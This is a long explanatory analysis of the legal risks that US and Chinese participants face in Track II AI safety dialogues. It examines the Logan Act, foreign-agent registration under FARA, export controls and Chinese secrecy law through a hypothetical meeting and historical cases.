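# Legal exposure of participants in unofficial AI diplomacy with rival states

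## What unofficial AI dialogues are and where the law touches them

Unofficial AI diplomacy consists of private meetings at which researchers, former officials and company staff from rival states, above all the United States and China, discuss the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The participants do not speak for their governments, though they generally hope their governments will listen. American participants are still subject to US rules on private diplomacy, foreign agents and technology exports, and Chinese participants are subject to China's laws on state secrets and espionage. Anyone who travels to the other side's country comes under its laws too. Legislators wrote most of these rules with spies, paid propagandists and exporters in mind, and it is often unclear how the rules apply to scientists at such meetings.

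Diplomats sort contacts between states by "tracks". In an official dialogue, or Track I, participants represent their governments. A Track 1.5 dialogue mixes private experts with serving officials who attend in a personal capacity. A Track II dialogue is a meeting on policy matters between private persons from different states, none of whom speaks for a government. Retired ministers and admirals count as private persons for this purpose. This helps to explain why organisers like to invite them, since they know how governments think and no longer need permission to talk about it. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, counts a dozen Track 1.5 and Track II discussions of AI between Chinese and Western groups since 2023.

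These labels come from diplomatic practice. A prosecutor or licensing officer will want to know what a participant did, at whose request and with what information, and they can't learn that from the label on a conference programme.

### Who meets, and what they produce

Non-profit organisations and university institutes convene most unofficial AI dialogues. For example, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund, an investment fund, convened the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. The Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists the delegates and records what they agreed.

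Sixteen Chinese and eight American delegates took part. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US Director of National Intelligence, led the Americans, who included a Stanford researcher, investors, an insurance executive, a consultant on Chinese technology and a policy executive from a technology trade association. Xu Lin, the Green Fund's chairman, led the Chinese group, who were mostly academics and people from industry associations. Two of them, Xiao Qian and Liang Zheng, work on AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and another runs Peking University's school of integrated circuits. China's leading universities are state institutions, so the term "private person" fits the Chinese delegates less well than the American ones.

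The discussions were off the record, so which individual said what stays private. But the published agreement lists the delegates' names and posts, and it attributes some positions to one side or the other. Chinese participants, for example, described their government's export measures on rare earths as a response to US restrictions on chips. The off-the-record rule is a promise among the participants, and neither government is a party to it.

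On AI, the delegates recommended that the two governments open talks on safety and security, focused on compatible evaluation and testing methods. They also proposed a high-level dialogue, staffed by leading laboratories and safety experts, on "loss of control", meaning situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Finally, they recommended that the two countries agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure.

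Other recommendations concerned matters on which Washington and Beijing disagree. The delegates asked for a joint technical body to clarify the criteria for export licences and a process to take companies and technologies off control lists. They also suggested that the United States ease conference visas for Chinese scholars who work on semiconductors and AI. Two private delegations thus negotiated a single document, addressed to both governments, that ranged from the testing of AI models to current trade disputes.

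Both sides also hoped that Track II meetings would lead to Track 1.5 and then to Track I, and that organisers would formally link them to official efforts in 2026, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. The passage on 6G wireless networks describes Track II as a source of a "technical menu" for official negotiators. Moving closer to government is a sensible ambition for people who want their advice to matter, but the closer a dialogue gets, the harder it is to describe as a purely private conversation.

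Neither delegation list includes anyone identified as working for a leading AI model developer, and the delegates recommended bringing AI companies in. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies, universities and specialist safety groups hold much of the newest knowledge about AI risks, while governments hold the power to act on it. Company engineers are therefore the most useful participants in a meeting on AI safety, but they also have the most unpublished technical information.

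Xiao points to a growing number of Track II meetings and to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a forum for scientists, as places where experts already discuss many of the technical issues. Yet she finds that direct contact between Chinese and American researchers has become increasingly limited, and she recommends online platforms or meetings in third countries. Experts, she writes, need to be able to disagree openly without fearing political, regulatory or reputational consequences for themselves or their employers. Her concern deserves to be taken seriously because she regularly takes part in such exchanges, though this also gives her an interest in the matter, and she offers no count of people who stayed away. When people give up lawful speech or contact because they fear legal consequences, lawyers call it a chilling effect.

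### The official talks alongside

Official dialogue on AI has been much rarer. The US and Chinese governments held talks in May 2024 and later that year agreed on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons (newsletter article, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). Formal discussion of AI risks then stopped for about two years. When President Trump visited China in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed the agreement on 19 May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

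In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, in talks that left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China's Commerce Ministry said the first AI exchange of this new phase took place during that month's trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). After Xi's state visit to the United States, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) announced a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents and a China-U.S. AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for the dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue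 amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it remained unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described plans for a dialogue there to share testing methods and set up the alert channel. After the meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips that same week, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

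While official talks were frozen, a private group that compared testing methods had no government negotiation to interfere with. Now the official and private agendas overlap. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* includes proposals from several Chinese scholars. One of them, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, wanted exchanges on incident reporting, model evaluation and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). A two-day Track II meeting might cover the same topics.

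In September 2026, 29 House Democrats wrote to the administration asking it to facilitate dialogue between American and Chinese AI researchers, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). The letter is a request from the minority party and does not give researchers permission to do anything.

### Four questions about legal risk

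The relevant laws come from different centuries and legal systems. Participants can sort these laws by asking whether they are negotiating, whom they are acting for, what technical information they are passing on, and what counts as a secret under the other side's law.

The Logan Act, a US statute of 1799, forbids citizens to negotiate without authority with foreign governments over disputes with the United States. Dialogue participants exchange views, but they also bargain over wording and sign texts that recommend policy changes. The Beijing agreement contained a shared analysis of export controls and proposals to change them. The relevant facts include who the foreign participants are, whether the subject is in dispute between the governments, and who receives the finished text.

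Other rules depend on whom a participant acts for. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) requires agents of foreign principals to register and disclose certain activities in the United States. A foreign principal may be a government, political party, organisation, company or individual. A separate criminal statute, Section 951, prohibits acting in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General. Other countries have their own registers. Ordinary conference arrangements can raise the issue, such as when a foreign co-host pays for the hotel or asks an American guest to take the group's recommendations to Congress. Public events can also raise it, as a forum held by Senator Bernie Sanders did in April 2026.

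Technical information falls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian goods, software and technology with possible military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive items under the EAR without a licence. For a speaker at a dialogue, it therefore matters what technical information they present, whether it is already public, and who receives it.

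Secrecy is the hardest of the four to judge from outside, because a visitor may not know what the host country has classified. Chinese law defines a state secret as a matter that bears on national security and interests and is restricted to certain people for a set time. China also protects work secrets, a wider category of information from official work that is not a state secret but would do harm if leaked. Language adds to the difficulty. The delegates in Beijing noted that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An American who asks about a model's safety failures may therefore seem, in translation, to be asking about national security. The same problem arises for the Chinese side, since Americans who have held security clearances know secrets that a Chinese participant cannot recognise.

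### An invented meeting

In a hypothetical case, six people meet for two days in Singapore and again some weeks later in Boston. None of them is a serving official, so this is a Track II dialogue.

One participant is an American evaluator at an AI company, where she tests whether new models could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Another is a former US official who still holds a security clearance. A third is a Chinese citizen who teaches at a US university. A Tsinghua professor and an engineer from a private Chinese AI company are travelling from China and may need their employers' approval for the trip. The British organiser invited everyone, wrote the agenda and agreed to keep the notes.

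The group begins with tests for dangerous capabilities. The evaluator could discuss only methods her company has published, but her Chinese colleagues would learn far more if she explained why one test had missed a dangerous ability and how her team fixed it. The engineer faces a similar choice about the weaknesses of his own company's models.

They then discuss verification by chip-level monitoring, which would use features of AI chips, or records the chips produce, to check whether a country is keeping to an agreed limit on training powerful models. They could easily discuss this in general terms, but a useful discussion would have to cover what the hardware can record and how a data centre operator might cheat. Those details are close to the technology that the United States is trying to keep from China.

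The last item is a joint statement to both governments that recommends common tests for dangerous capabilities and a trial of chip monitoring. The former official improves the draft by explaining which phrases Washington would reject, and the Tsinghua professor does the same for Beijing. The same six people finish the text in Boston, on American soil, and return to the technical questions they left open in Singapore.

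The organiser has not said who is paying for the flights or whether anyone in either government asked for the statement. It is also unclear whether the engineer's employer is on the Entity List and whether the Tsinghua professor will report to a ministry on his return. Participants in real dialogues often do not know these things about one another either.

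## The Logan Act and the ban on private diplomacy

In 1798, as the United States and France drifted into an undeclared naval war, a Pennsylvania doctor named George Logan sailed to France on a private peace mission. He carried a letter of introduction from Vice President Thomas Jefferson, who led the opposition to President John Adams, and the French government received him warmly. Logan claimed no public authority and said he only wanted to prevent a war. Adams thought the opposition had sent Logan as its envoy and that his visit encouraged France to delay peace talks until after the next American election. Congress responded with the Logan Act, which Adams signed on 30 January 1799. It came too late to apply to Logan's trip, and Logan later tried and failed to have it repealed as a senator.

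The Act makes it a crime for a US citizen to deal directly or indirectly with a foreign government, or with its officer or agent, "without authority of the United States" and with intent to influence that government's conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat US measures. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine. Citizens may still ask a foreign government to redress an injury they have suffered themselves.

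Courts have said very little about what these words mean. The fullest official reading is *The Logan Act* (2020), an opinion by the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. The department made it public in January 2025. Courts don't have to follow it, and the office had an interest in keeping a statute that protects presidential power, but the opinion is the best available guide to what a federal prosecutor would argue.

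### Citizens and those who help them

The Act applies to American citizens wherever they are. In the hypothetical meeting, it covers the company evaluator and the former US official in Singapore just as it would in Boston. It does not cover the Chinese citizen who teaches at a US university, the Tsinghua professor, the Chinese engineer or the British organiser.

However, the Justice Department says that general criminal law punishes anyone who aids or induces a federal crime as if they had committed it. The British organiser wrote the agenda and invited everyone, so a prosecutor could in theory call him an accomplice. The prosecutor would have to show that one of the two Americans broke the Act and that the organiser knowingly helped. A charge over help given in Singapore would also raise the question of whether US law applies to a foreigner there. The risk is remote, but it increases once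 the group moves to Boston.

### What counts as permission

Lawyers disagree about who can give the "authority of the United States". *The Logan Act*, from the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, describes two possible readings. Under the first, a citizen needs the president's approval. Under the second, the Act covers only people with no public status, so members of Congress could act with authority even when the president disapproves.

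The Justice Department takes the narrower view that authority must come from the executive branch. Members of Congress may gather information abroad for their legislative work, but they may not negotiate. On this view, a senator who hosts an AI panel cannot authorise the guests to bargain with Beijing.

Permission for private diplomacy can be informal. In 1961, a private American committee negotiated with Cuba to exchange tractors for prisoners. Nicholas Katzenbach, a senior Justice Department lawyer, wrote that the talks "might be of doubtful legality" if the president had not indicated that he had no objection. The department also accepts that an invitation to join an official mission can imply authority, as can a passport or visa approval for a specific, stated purpose.

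If the former official in the invented meeting sent the State Department the agenda before leaving for Singapore, and the department replied that it had no objection, she would have a strong defence as long as the group kept to that agenda. Her defence would be much weaker if she only mentioned the trip to an old colleague who wished her luck. Silence from officials might show that they knew about the meeting, but it is harder to read as a decision to allow it. A US visa for the Tsinghua professor to attend the Boston session might help a little, although it authorises his travel and not the Americans' diplomacy.

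American participants have no standard form for requesting permission. From 1934 to 1960 the State Department had rules for citizens who wanted to assist foreign governments in matters before the department. Since then it has granted permission case by case.

### Is a professor a foreign official?

The Act applies to dealings with a foreign government or "any officer or agent thereof". The Justice Department defines neither term, which is the largest gap in its reading of the Act for Track II participants. In ordinary usage, an officer holds a government post and an agent acts on a government's behalf. A state salary alone does not make a professor at a state university either one.

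But many Chinese AI scholars also advise their government. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who spoke at Senator Bernie Sanders's AI panel on Capitol Hill in April 2026, also chairs an AI governance committee backed by China's Ministry of Science and Technology, according to Fox News. Advising a ministry still differs from acting for it. The Tsinghua professor in the hypothetical meeting would look more like an agent if a ministry had sent him, told him what to propose or asked him to bring back an American answer.

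Even if the professor is not an agent, the Logan Act also covers communicating "indirectly" with a foreign government. An American who asks him to deliver a proposal to a ministry is communicating with the ministry through him. The two Americans therefore need to know what he plans to do with their ideas as well as where he works.

Participants may not be able to find out whether a foreign counterpart is working for a government. On 1 December 2026, a grand jury indicted a Chinese citizen whom border officers had encountered at Detroit's airport in September. The Justice Department's *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026) lists the charges as acting as an unregistered foreign agent and making false statements. According to CBS News' *Feds accuse Chinese citizen of gathering intel in U.S* (2026), prosecutors allege that she collected intelligence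 on repeated visits while claiming to work for a think tank. Prosecutors still have to prove these accusations, which do not involve the Logan Act, but they show why a think-tank business card is weak evidence of who a visitor works for. An American deceived by such a visitor could still answer a Logan Act charge by arguing that he never meant to influence a government.

Whether the Act applies also depends on the form of the communication. The Justice Department says newspaper articles and speeches about foreign policy fall outside the Act because they are not addressed to a foreign government. An open letter usually falls outside it too, unless the circumstances suggest the writer wants to start an exchange. A private message can violate the Act even if nobody replies.

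How the group delivers the joint statement from the invented meeting could therefore matter more than how it is worded. If the group publishes the text for anyone to read, it resembles an open letter. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, likewise describes the Sanders panel as a "joint warning" at a public meeting. If the Tsinghua professor instead carries an unpublished draft to a ministry and returns with changes, the Americans are much closer to corresponding with the Chinese government.

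An uncomfortably similar case arose in 1803, when Spain used legal opinions from several prominent American lawyers to reject American claims for compensation in a shipping dispute. The lawyers were private experts who had answered a technical question, but James Madison, then secretary of state, believed they had broken the Act, and a Senate committee agreed. The administration never prosecuted them.

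### Is AI safety a dispute with the United States?

The Justice Department applies the phrase "dispute or controversy" to matters that are the subject of diplomacy between the United States and another country, so public argument about a subject isn't enough. In 1962 the department's lawyers concluded that private talks to free prisoners from the Bay of Pigs invasion were lawful, partly because the United States and Cuba were not negotiating over the prisoners.

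By this test, discussing AI safety carried fairly little legal risk while official US-China talks on it were frozen. The risk is higher now that those talks have resumed. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September 2026 summit ended without a formal AI agreement, so there are still terms to negotiate.

A friendly tone does not exempt the talks from the Act. The Justice Department argues that even amicable negotiations can involve competing interests. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), for example, the former officials say that safety talks would show Washington where Beijing is advancing and where it is vulnerable. A general conversation about dangerous AI would still be hard to call a dispute, but it would be much easier to apply the Act to a proposal about what China should accept in the next round of official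 talks.

Good intentions are not a complete defence either. According to the Justice Department, a citizen who interferes in a specific official dispute can have the required intent "whether to help or to hinder" the United States. If the evaluator pressed Chinese officials without permission to accept exactly the tests Washington wants, her patriotic motive would not prevent her from meeting the first half of the intent requirement.

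The second half, on defeating US "measures", does require an aim to frustrate a concrete American policy. Export controls on advanced chips clearly qualify because the government has published them as binding rules. Participants may still criticise the controls or ask Washington to relax them, since a citizen who lobbies their own government is not corresponding with a foreign one. The former official would face far greater legal risk if she privately advised a Chinese ministry to withhold rare earths until Washington relaxed the chip controls.

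A joint statement addressed to both governments, like the one in the invented meeting, makes it easy to prove that the group intended to influence China's conduct. The defence would have to rely on other arguments, such as that the group published the statement openly, that no participant acted for Beijing, or that the proposals did not concern an official dispute. The drafting sessions could be harder to defend than the finished text. If the Tsinghua professor is taking instructions from a ministry while he and the former official settle the wording, their work starts to look like a negotiation.

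The closest historical parallel to a Track II meeting is a 1917 socialist peace conference in Stockholm. The State Department refused passports to Americans who wanted to attend, and Secretary of State Robert Lansing warned that attendance would violate the Act. But the department also said it would not invoke the Act against unofficial conferences that discussed peace "in the abstract" and did not try to interfere in the final terms of the war. It objected to Stockholm partly because hostile governments had given some delegates semi-official status.

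That distinction still works reasonably well. A private seminar on how to test AI models, followed by a published paper, is on the safe side of it. The risk grows when the counterparts have official instructions and the group starts drafting terms for a negotiation already under way.

The exception for personal injuries would let an American company ask Chinese authorities for compensation if a Chinese firm had stolen its software, but it would not cover these participants' discussions of AI policy.

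### Two indictments and many accusations

Prosecutors have charged only two people under the Logan Act, and neither was convicted. In 1803 a grand jury indicted Francis Flournoy, a Kentucky farmer, for a newspaper article that supported an alliance between France and an independent western America. He apparently fled the state, and the case went no further. The Justice Department now considers the charge mistaken because Flournoy wrote to a newspaper, not a foreign government.

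The second case fits the text better. Jonas Levy, an American businessman, wrote to Mexico's president in 1851 urging him to reject a treaty with the United States. The treaty would have helped a rival group build a railway across southern Mexico, and Levy had his own plans for the route. A grand jury indicted him in 1852, but the Mexican president refused to hand over the letter and prosecutors dropped the case. A modern prosecutor might have the same difficulty getting evidence from Beijing, though emails and an organiser's notes would be easier to obtain than Levy's letter.

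More recent inquiries have ended without a Logan Act charge. During the presidential transition of 2016-17, Michael Flynn, Trump's choice for national security adviser, discussed policy with Russia's ambassador. According to The New York Sun's *The Logan Act, D.C.’s Favorite MacGuffin, Emerges in Abrego Garcia Deportation Drama*, officials used the Act as a pretext for investigating him. Flynn pleaded guilty in 2017 to making false statements to the FBI, and Trump pardoned him in 2020. His case shows that an interview about the rarely used Logan Act can lead to a false-statement charge, which prosecutors bring frequently.

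John Kerry, a former secretary of state who had helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, met Iran's foreign minister in April 2018. His spokesman said Kerry had urged Iran to keep to the agreement. Straight Arrow News' *Watchdog accuses Trump of breaking the law with reported Netanyahu call* notes that Trump accused Kerry of violating the Act. Geoffrey Berman, then the US attorney in Manhattan, later said the Justice Department had pressed his office to prosecute Kerry. He said his office declined and the department then sent the case to federal prosecutors in Maryland, who also declined.

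The law professor Stephen Vladeck argued that Kerry had not broken the Act because he was trying to preserve what was still US policy. This is a good answer to the claim that Kerry meant to defeat US measures, but a weaker one to the claim that he interfered in a dispute, at least on the reading the Justice Department adopted two years later. Berman's account gives only his side of a conflict with his superiors. If it is accurate, a modern prosecution under the Act came closer than the lack of such cases suggests, and the decisions of individual prosecutors prevented it.

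Politicians still use the Act against opponents. In July 2026, 14 House Republicans asked the Justice Department to investigate the New York mayor's office over a planned meeting with Iran's ambassador to the United Nations (McDowell, Fuller et al., 2026). They described the Act as a ban on negotiating "on behalf of the United States". The statute contains no such limit, and Logan never claimed to speak for his government.

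One of the signatories, Representative Pat Harrigan, had criticised the Sanders panel three months earlier, writing on X that Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table" in decisions about American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also objected to the event, and Pekingnology, a newsletter on China, records a hostile editorial in *The Washington Post*. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists could sit down with each other, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). The critics Fox News quoted attacked the panel's politics but did not accuse anyone of breaking the Logan Act. Harrigan's signature on the July letter suggests that such critics could easily go on to make that accusation.

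### Would the Act survive in court?

Critics argue on constitutional grounds that the Act is too vague, restricts free speech, and has lapsed through long disuse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Logan Act* gives these doubts as one probable reason for the lack of prosecutions.

The vagueness argument has some judicial support. In *Waldron v. British Petroleum* (1964), a businessman brought an antitrust suit over Iranian oil, and an oil company responded that he had violated the Logan Act by negotiating with Iran's national oil company. The federal court in New York called the Act's constitutionality a "doubtful question" because "defeat" and "measures" had no settled meaning. It did not strike the Act down, because it could decide the dispute without doing so. In 1978 a Justice Department task force called the Act "quite possibly unconstitutional", though it admitted it had not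 studied the question thoroughly.

By 2020 the Justice Department had changed its position. It replied that other criminal laws use the same words and that the intent requirement protects people who break the rule by accident. This is a reasonable answer for someone who secretly urges a foreign president to reject a treaty. It helps a Track II participant less, because she knows she wants to influence China's AI policy but is unsure whether the subject counts as a dispute and whether the professor counts as an agent.

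On free speech, the department relies mainly on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court allowed Congress to ban expert advice to foreign terrorist organisations, even advice about peaceful activities. The department argues that the Logan Act is similarly narrow because Americans may say whatever they like in public and lose only the right to press certain matters on foreign governments.

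The comparison is weaker than the department suggests. The government publishes a list of terrorist organisations, so a speaker can check it in advance. The Logan Act has no equivalent list of disputes, and it covers dealings with every foreign government, including allies. The department considered only whether the Act is valid in general. It left open whether a particular prosecution might violate the Constitution, and a scientist charged over a discussion of AI testing would have a strong constitutional defence.

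The argument that the Act has lapsed through disuse is the weakest of the three. The Supreme Court held in 1953 that the executive branch does not repeal a law by failing to enforce it, and the *Waldron* court rejected the disuse argument for the Logan Act itself. Congress has also kept the Act despite many chances to abolish it. In 1978 Senator Edward Kennedy tried to drop it from a revised criminal code as archaic, but Senator James Allen objected and the Senate restored it. Congress amended the penalty as recently as 1994.

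### Why an unused law can still deter

Allen defended the Act in 1978 as "a deterrent to individuals" who wanted to conduct foreign negotiations. That argument does not depend on convictions, because even an investigation that ends without a charge can leave a participant with legal fees, months of worry and perhaps a strained relationship with an employer. For the former official in the invented meeting, an open inquiry could also complicate her security clearance.

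Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, which is longer than a presidential term. One administration may welcome a meeting that the next finds suspicious, so participants have good reason to keep written evidence of any permission they receive.

Careless summaries also make the Act look broader than it is. The Congressional Research Service's *Conducting Foreign Relations Without Authority* reproduces the text without the clause on intent. A company lawyer who relied on that version might think any unauthorised conversation with a foreign official about a dispute was a crime, and advise the evaluator not to travel.

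Yet the Act has not stopped the dialogues. Ruwitch's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) describes an informal network of US-China meetings at think tanks and universities. In the 2026 Brookings podcast *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman discusses his seven years in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. People who expected to be prosecuted would be unlikely to discuss their participation publicly. The Act probably has more effect on newcomers and cautious employers, who know the law exists but have not seen how rarely it is enforced.

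## When a dialogue participant becomes a foreign agent under US law

Unlike the Logan Act, which applies to American citizens who deal with foreign governments, the US foreign-agent laws apply to people of any nationality who do certain things inside the United States on behalf of someone abroad. These laws matter little while the hypothetical meeting is in Singapore, but they could apply to all six participants if it were held in Boston.

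Congress passed FARA in response to foreign propaganda in the years before the Second World War. It hoped that a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter the propagandists, according to *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules* on FARA.us, a website run by the law firm Caplin & Drysdale. The Act allows people to speak for a foreign government as long as they do so openly.

A person must register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act if they act for a foreign principal, at its order or request or under its direction or control, and carry out one of the activities listed in the Act within the United States, unless an exemption applies.

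### Foreign principals include private people

The first test is broad under the statute, which is reproduced in the Justice Department's *FARA Index and Act*. It covers foreign governments and political parties, any organisation that has its main office abroad or was formed under foreign law, and any individual outside the United States, except a US citizen whose home is in the country.

Tsinghua University and the Chinese engineer's employer therefore both qualify as foreign principals. So does the British organiser when he emails the Americans from London, because the definition covers allies as well as rivals. The Chinese citizen who teaches at a US university is not a foreign principal while he is in the country, and his nationality doesn't make him anyone's agent.

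The Tsinghua professor is harder to classify as a foreign principal. The definition covers individuals "outside of the United States", so while he is in Boston a prosecutor would probably argue that the principal is his university or a ministry behind him. The prosecutor would not have to prove which one, because the Act does not require proof of a principal's specific identity when the principal is abroad.

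### The trouble with "request"

An agent under FARA can be a foreign principal's employee or representative, or anyone who acts "in any other capacity" at its order or request, or under its direction or control. An order is fairly easy to recognise, but a request could be almost anything, and participants in a dialogue routinely ask each other for things.

The main judicial guidance comes from *Attorney General v. Irish Northern Aid Committee*, a 1982 decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. The committee, an American group, had registered in 1971 under threat of enforcement and named a Belfast organisation as its foreign principal. The government sued because it believed the real principal was the Irish Republican Army. The committee argued that nobody could be an agent unless the principal controlled them. The court rejected that argument but worried that the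 statute's word "request" could be read too broadly, so it placed the word "somewhere between a command and a plea".

The court looked in particular at whether the foreign principal had singled out a person or small group and whether it had asked for a specific action. Americans who sent food and clothing to Italian earthquake victims were not agents of Italy, because the appeal went out to everyone. The court also discussed a congressman who visits Turkey, hears officials argue for their preferred policies and supports those policies at home. He has acted independently, even though Turkey benefits.

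Both points count against a Track II dialogue, because it consists of a small, named group whose members often discuss specific next steps. If the Tsinghua professor asks the evaluator to send a particular paragraph to a particular Senate committee, he has identified both the person and the action.

*The Scope of Agency Under FARA*, guidance the Justice Department issued in May 2020, gives participants more protection. The department reads "request" as implying that the principal has some power over the agent or that the agent feels some obligation to comply, so persuasion alone is not enough. It also considers whether the person received money or faced threats, whether they believe the position and have their own reasons for it, and whether they have a continuing relationship with the principal.

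In one of the department's examples, an importer who lobbies against tariffs on Chinese goods has an obvious interest of his own, but it is less obvious what he would gain by defending China's treatment of Tibetan monks. By the same reasoning, the evaluator has good professional reasons to promote common tests for dangerous capabilities, but she would find it harder to explain why she had started defending China's controls on rare earths.

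Payment can change how a person's earlier and later conduct looks. Billy Carter, President Jimmy Carter's brother, may sincerely have wanted better relations between the United States and Libya. But once he accepted a loan of at least $200,000 from the Libyan government, the Justice Department no longer regarded his lobbying as independent.

Relying on the 2020 guidance alone is risky, because the Justice Department has sometimes taken a stricter view in individual cases. In December 2023 it considered an American non-profit that worked on atrocity crimes and planned to train a foreign government's officials and give them information. The non-profit would take no money from that government and would decide for itself what to share, but the department still found an agency relationship, according to *FARA Advisory Opinions Impacting Nonprofits*, a digest by the International Center for Not-for-Profit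 Law. The department then held that the non-profit's own submissions to the State Department and the Treasury required registration, although the foreign government had no say in them.

On that reasoning, an American who agrees to train a Chinese ministry's staff in AI testing could have to register for later policy work in Washington that nobody in Beijing requested. This is hard to reconcile with guidance that tries to separate independent speech from speech for a principal. ICNL campaigns against broad readings of FARA, but its summary quotes the department's reasoning directly. ICNL's *FARA Comment to Justice Department* (2025) also reports that the department told a Pennsylvania church to register for printing signs at the request of European visitors who were attending a rally.

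The Act also covers people who act at the request of an intermediary that a foreign principal supervises or mostly funds. An American who takes instructions from a US non-profit should therefore ask who pays for the non-profit's dialogue programme. The 2020 guidance expressly leaves the limits of this provision open.

### What a participant has to do in the United States

A foreign principal's agent must register only if they also do something on the Act's list. The broadest item is "political activities", which include anything a person does with the intention or expectation of influencing US officials, or any section of the American public, on US policy or on the political interests of a foreign government. A joint statement asking Washington to adopt common AI tests qualifies. The Act separately lists representing a foreign principal's interests before US officials and collecting or paying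 out money in the principal's interest.

The list also includes "political consultants", whom the Act defines as people who inform or advise anyone about US policy. Read literally, this would cover the former official if she told the Tsinghua professor, at a foreign principal's request, which phrases Washington would reject. The Justice Department has long read the term more narrowly. According to Covington's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act (“FARA”)* (2026), a guide by a US law firm, the department told Congress in 1989 that Henry Kissinger did not have to register for only advising foreign clients. He would have had to register if he had arranged meetings with US officials for them. But Covington warns that private advice on how to influence US policy might still require registration.

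Activities have to take place "within the United States", which seems to exclude the Singapore session, but the department has read this phrase broadly too. In 2017 it rejected the argument that people were outside the Act simply because they did the work abroad. In another case it relied on Americans being able to view a company's online platform. No federal court has ruled on this approach, according to Covington. In September 2024 the department excused a consultant to a foreign foundation because both the work and its intended audience were abroad, ICNL reports. The participants in the invented meeting couldn't claim a foreign audience for a statement addressed to Washington, even if they posted it online before leaving Singapore.

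The Act sets no minimum. A single meeting with an official can be enough, and so can one report distributed for a foreign principal.

### How scientists lose the academic exemption

FARA exempts people who engage "only" in genuine religious, academic, scientific or artistic pursuits. Many universities and think tanks rely on this exemption, as Inside Political Law's *DOJ Releases FARA Advisory Opinions That Scrutinize Nonprofit Activity* (2022) explains. But Justice Department regulations deny it to anyone who engages in political activities for a foreign principal.

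On the first day in Boston, the group compares ways to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. This is scientific work, so the exemption should cover it even if a participant has come at a foreign university's request. On the second day, the group drafts a recommendation to the US government. Anyone doing this for a foreign principal loses the exemption for the whole programme, including the scientific half, because it covers only people who engage "only" in exempt work. The Act also refers to people "agreeing to engage" only in such work, so on a strict reading, a participant who agrees in advance to help produce a policy statement could lose the exemption before the meeting starts.

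People who act for themselves don't need an exemption. This is the better argument for most scientists at a dialogue, whose views on AI safety long predate the invitation.

The Justice Department has applied the exemption through advisory opinions, letters that tell people whether a planned activity requires registration. In January 2022 it told a foreign university's vice president for government relations to register, even though the university received no money from its government. The job involved seeking grants from the State Department and managing relations with US officials. In October 2021 it told an exchange charity that a foreign government had founded to increase goodwill towards the country to register. Much of the charity's work might have been academic, but the department required registration because some of it aimed to influence American opinion about that government.

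A December 2025 opinion was more favourable. It concerned a foreign non-profit that was helping to set up an American one that would fund foreign-language teaching. ICNL reports that the academic exemption applied as long as the new organisation avoided political activities. Unlike language teaching, a dialogue that exists to advise governments usually can't meet that condition.

### Conferences, flights and shared costs

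The most reassuring opinion for dialogue participants concerned an American who had retired from government or military service and become a journalist. A foreign government invited him to a conference in its own country and offered to cover flights, hotels and reasonable meals, but it paid no fee and did not tell the invited journalists what to write. In its reply of 22 August 2024, *Request for an Advisory Opinion Pursuant to 28 C.F.R. § 5.2* (2024), the Justice Department said he did not have to register if he came home "without obligation" to his hosts.

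The department has also excused an American non-profit that, on its own initiative, sent retired military officers to lecture foreign officials and lobbied Congress to improve that country's security. In October 2024, the department gave a similar answer to US law professors about a report for an American non-profit. The non-profit's foreign subsidiary helped them understand another country's climate and trade policies, but this help did not make the subsidiary their principal. These cases resemble the ordinary work of a dialogue, in which Americans learn from foreign colleagues and then write what they think.

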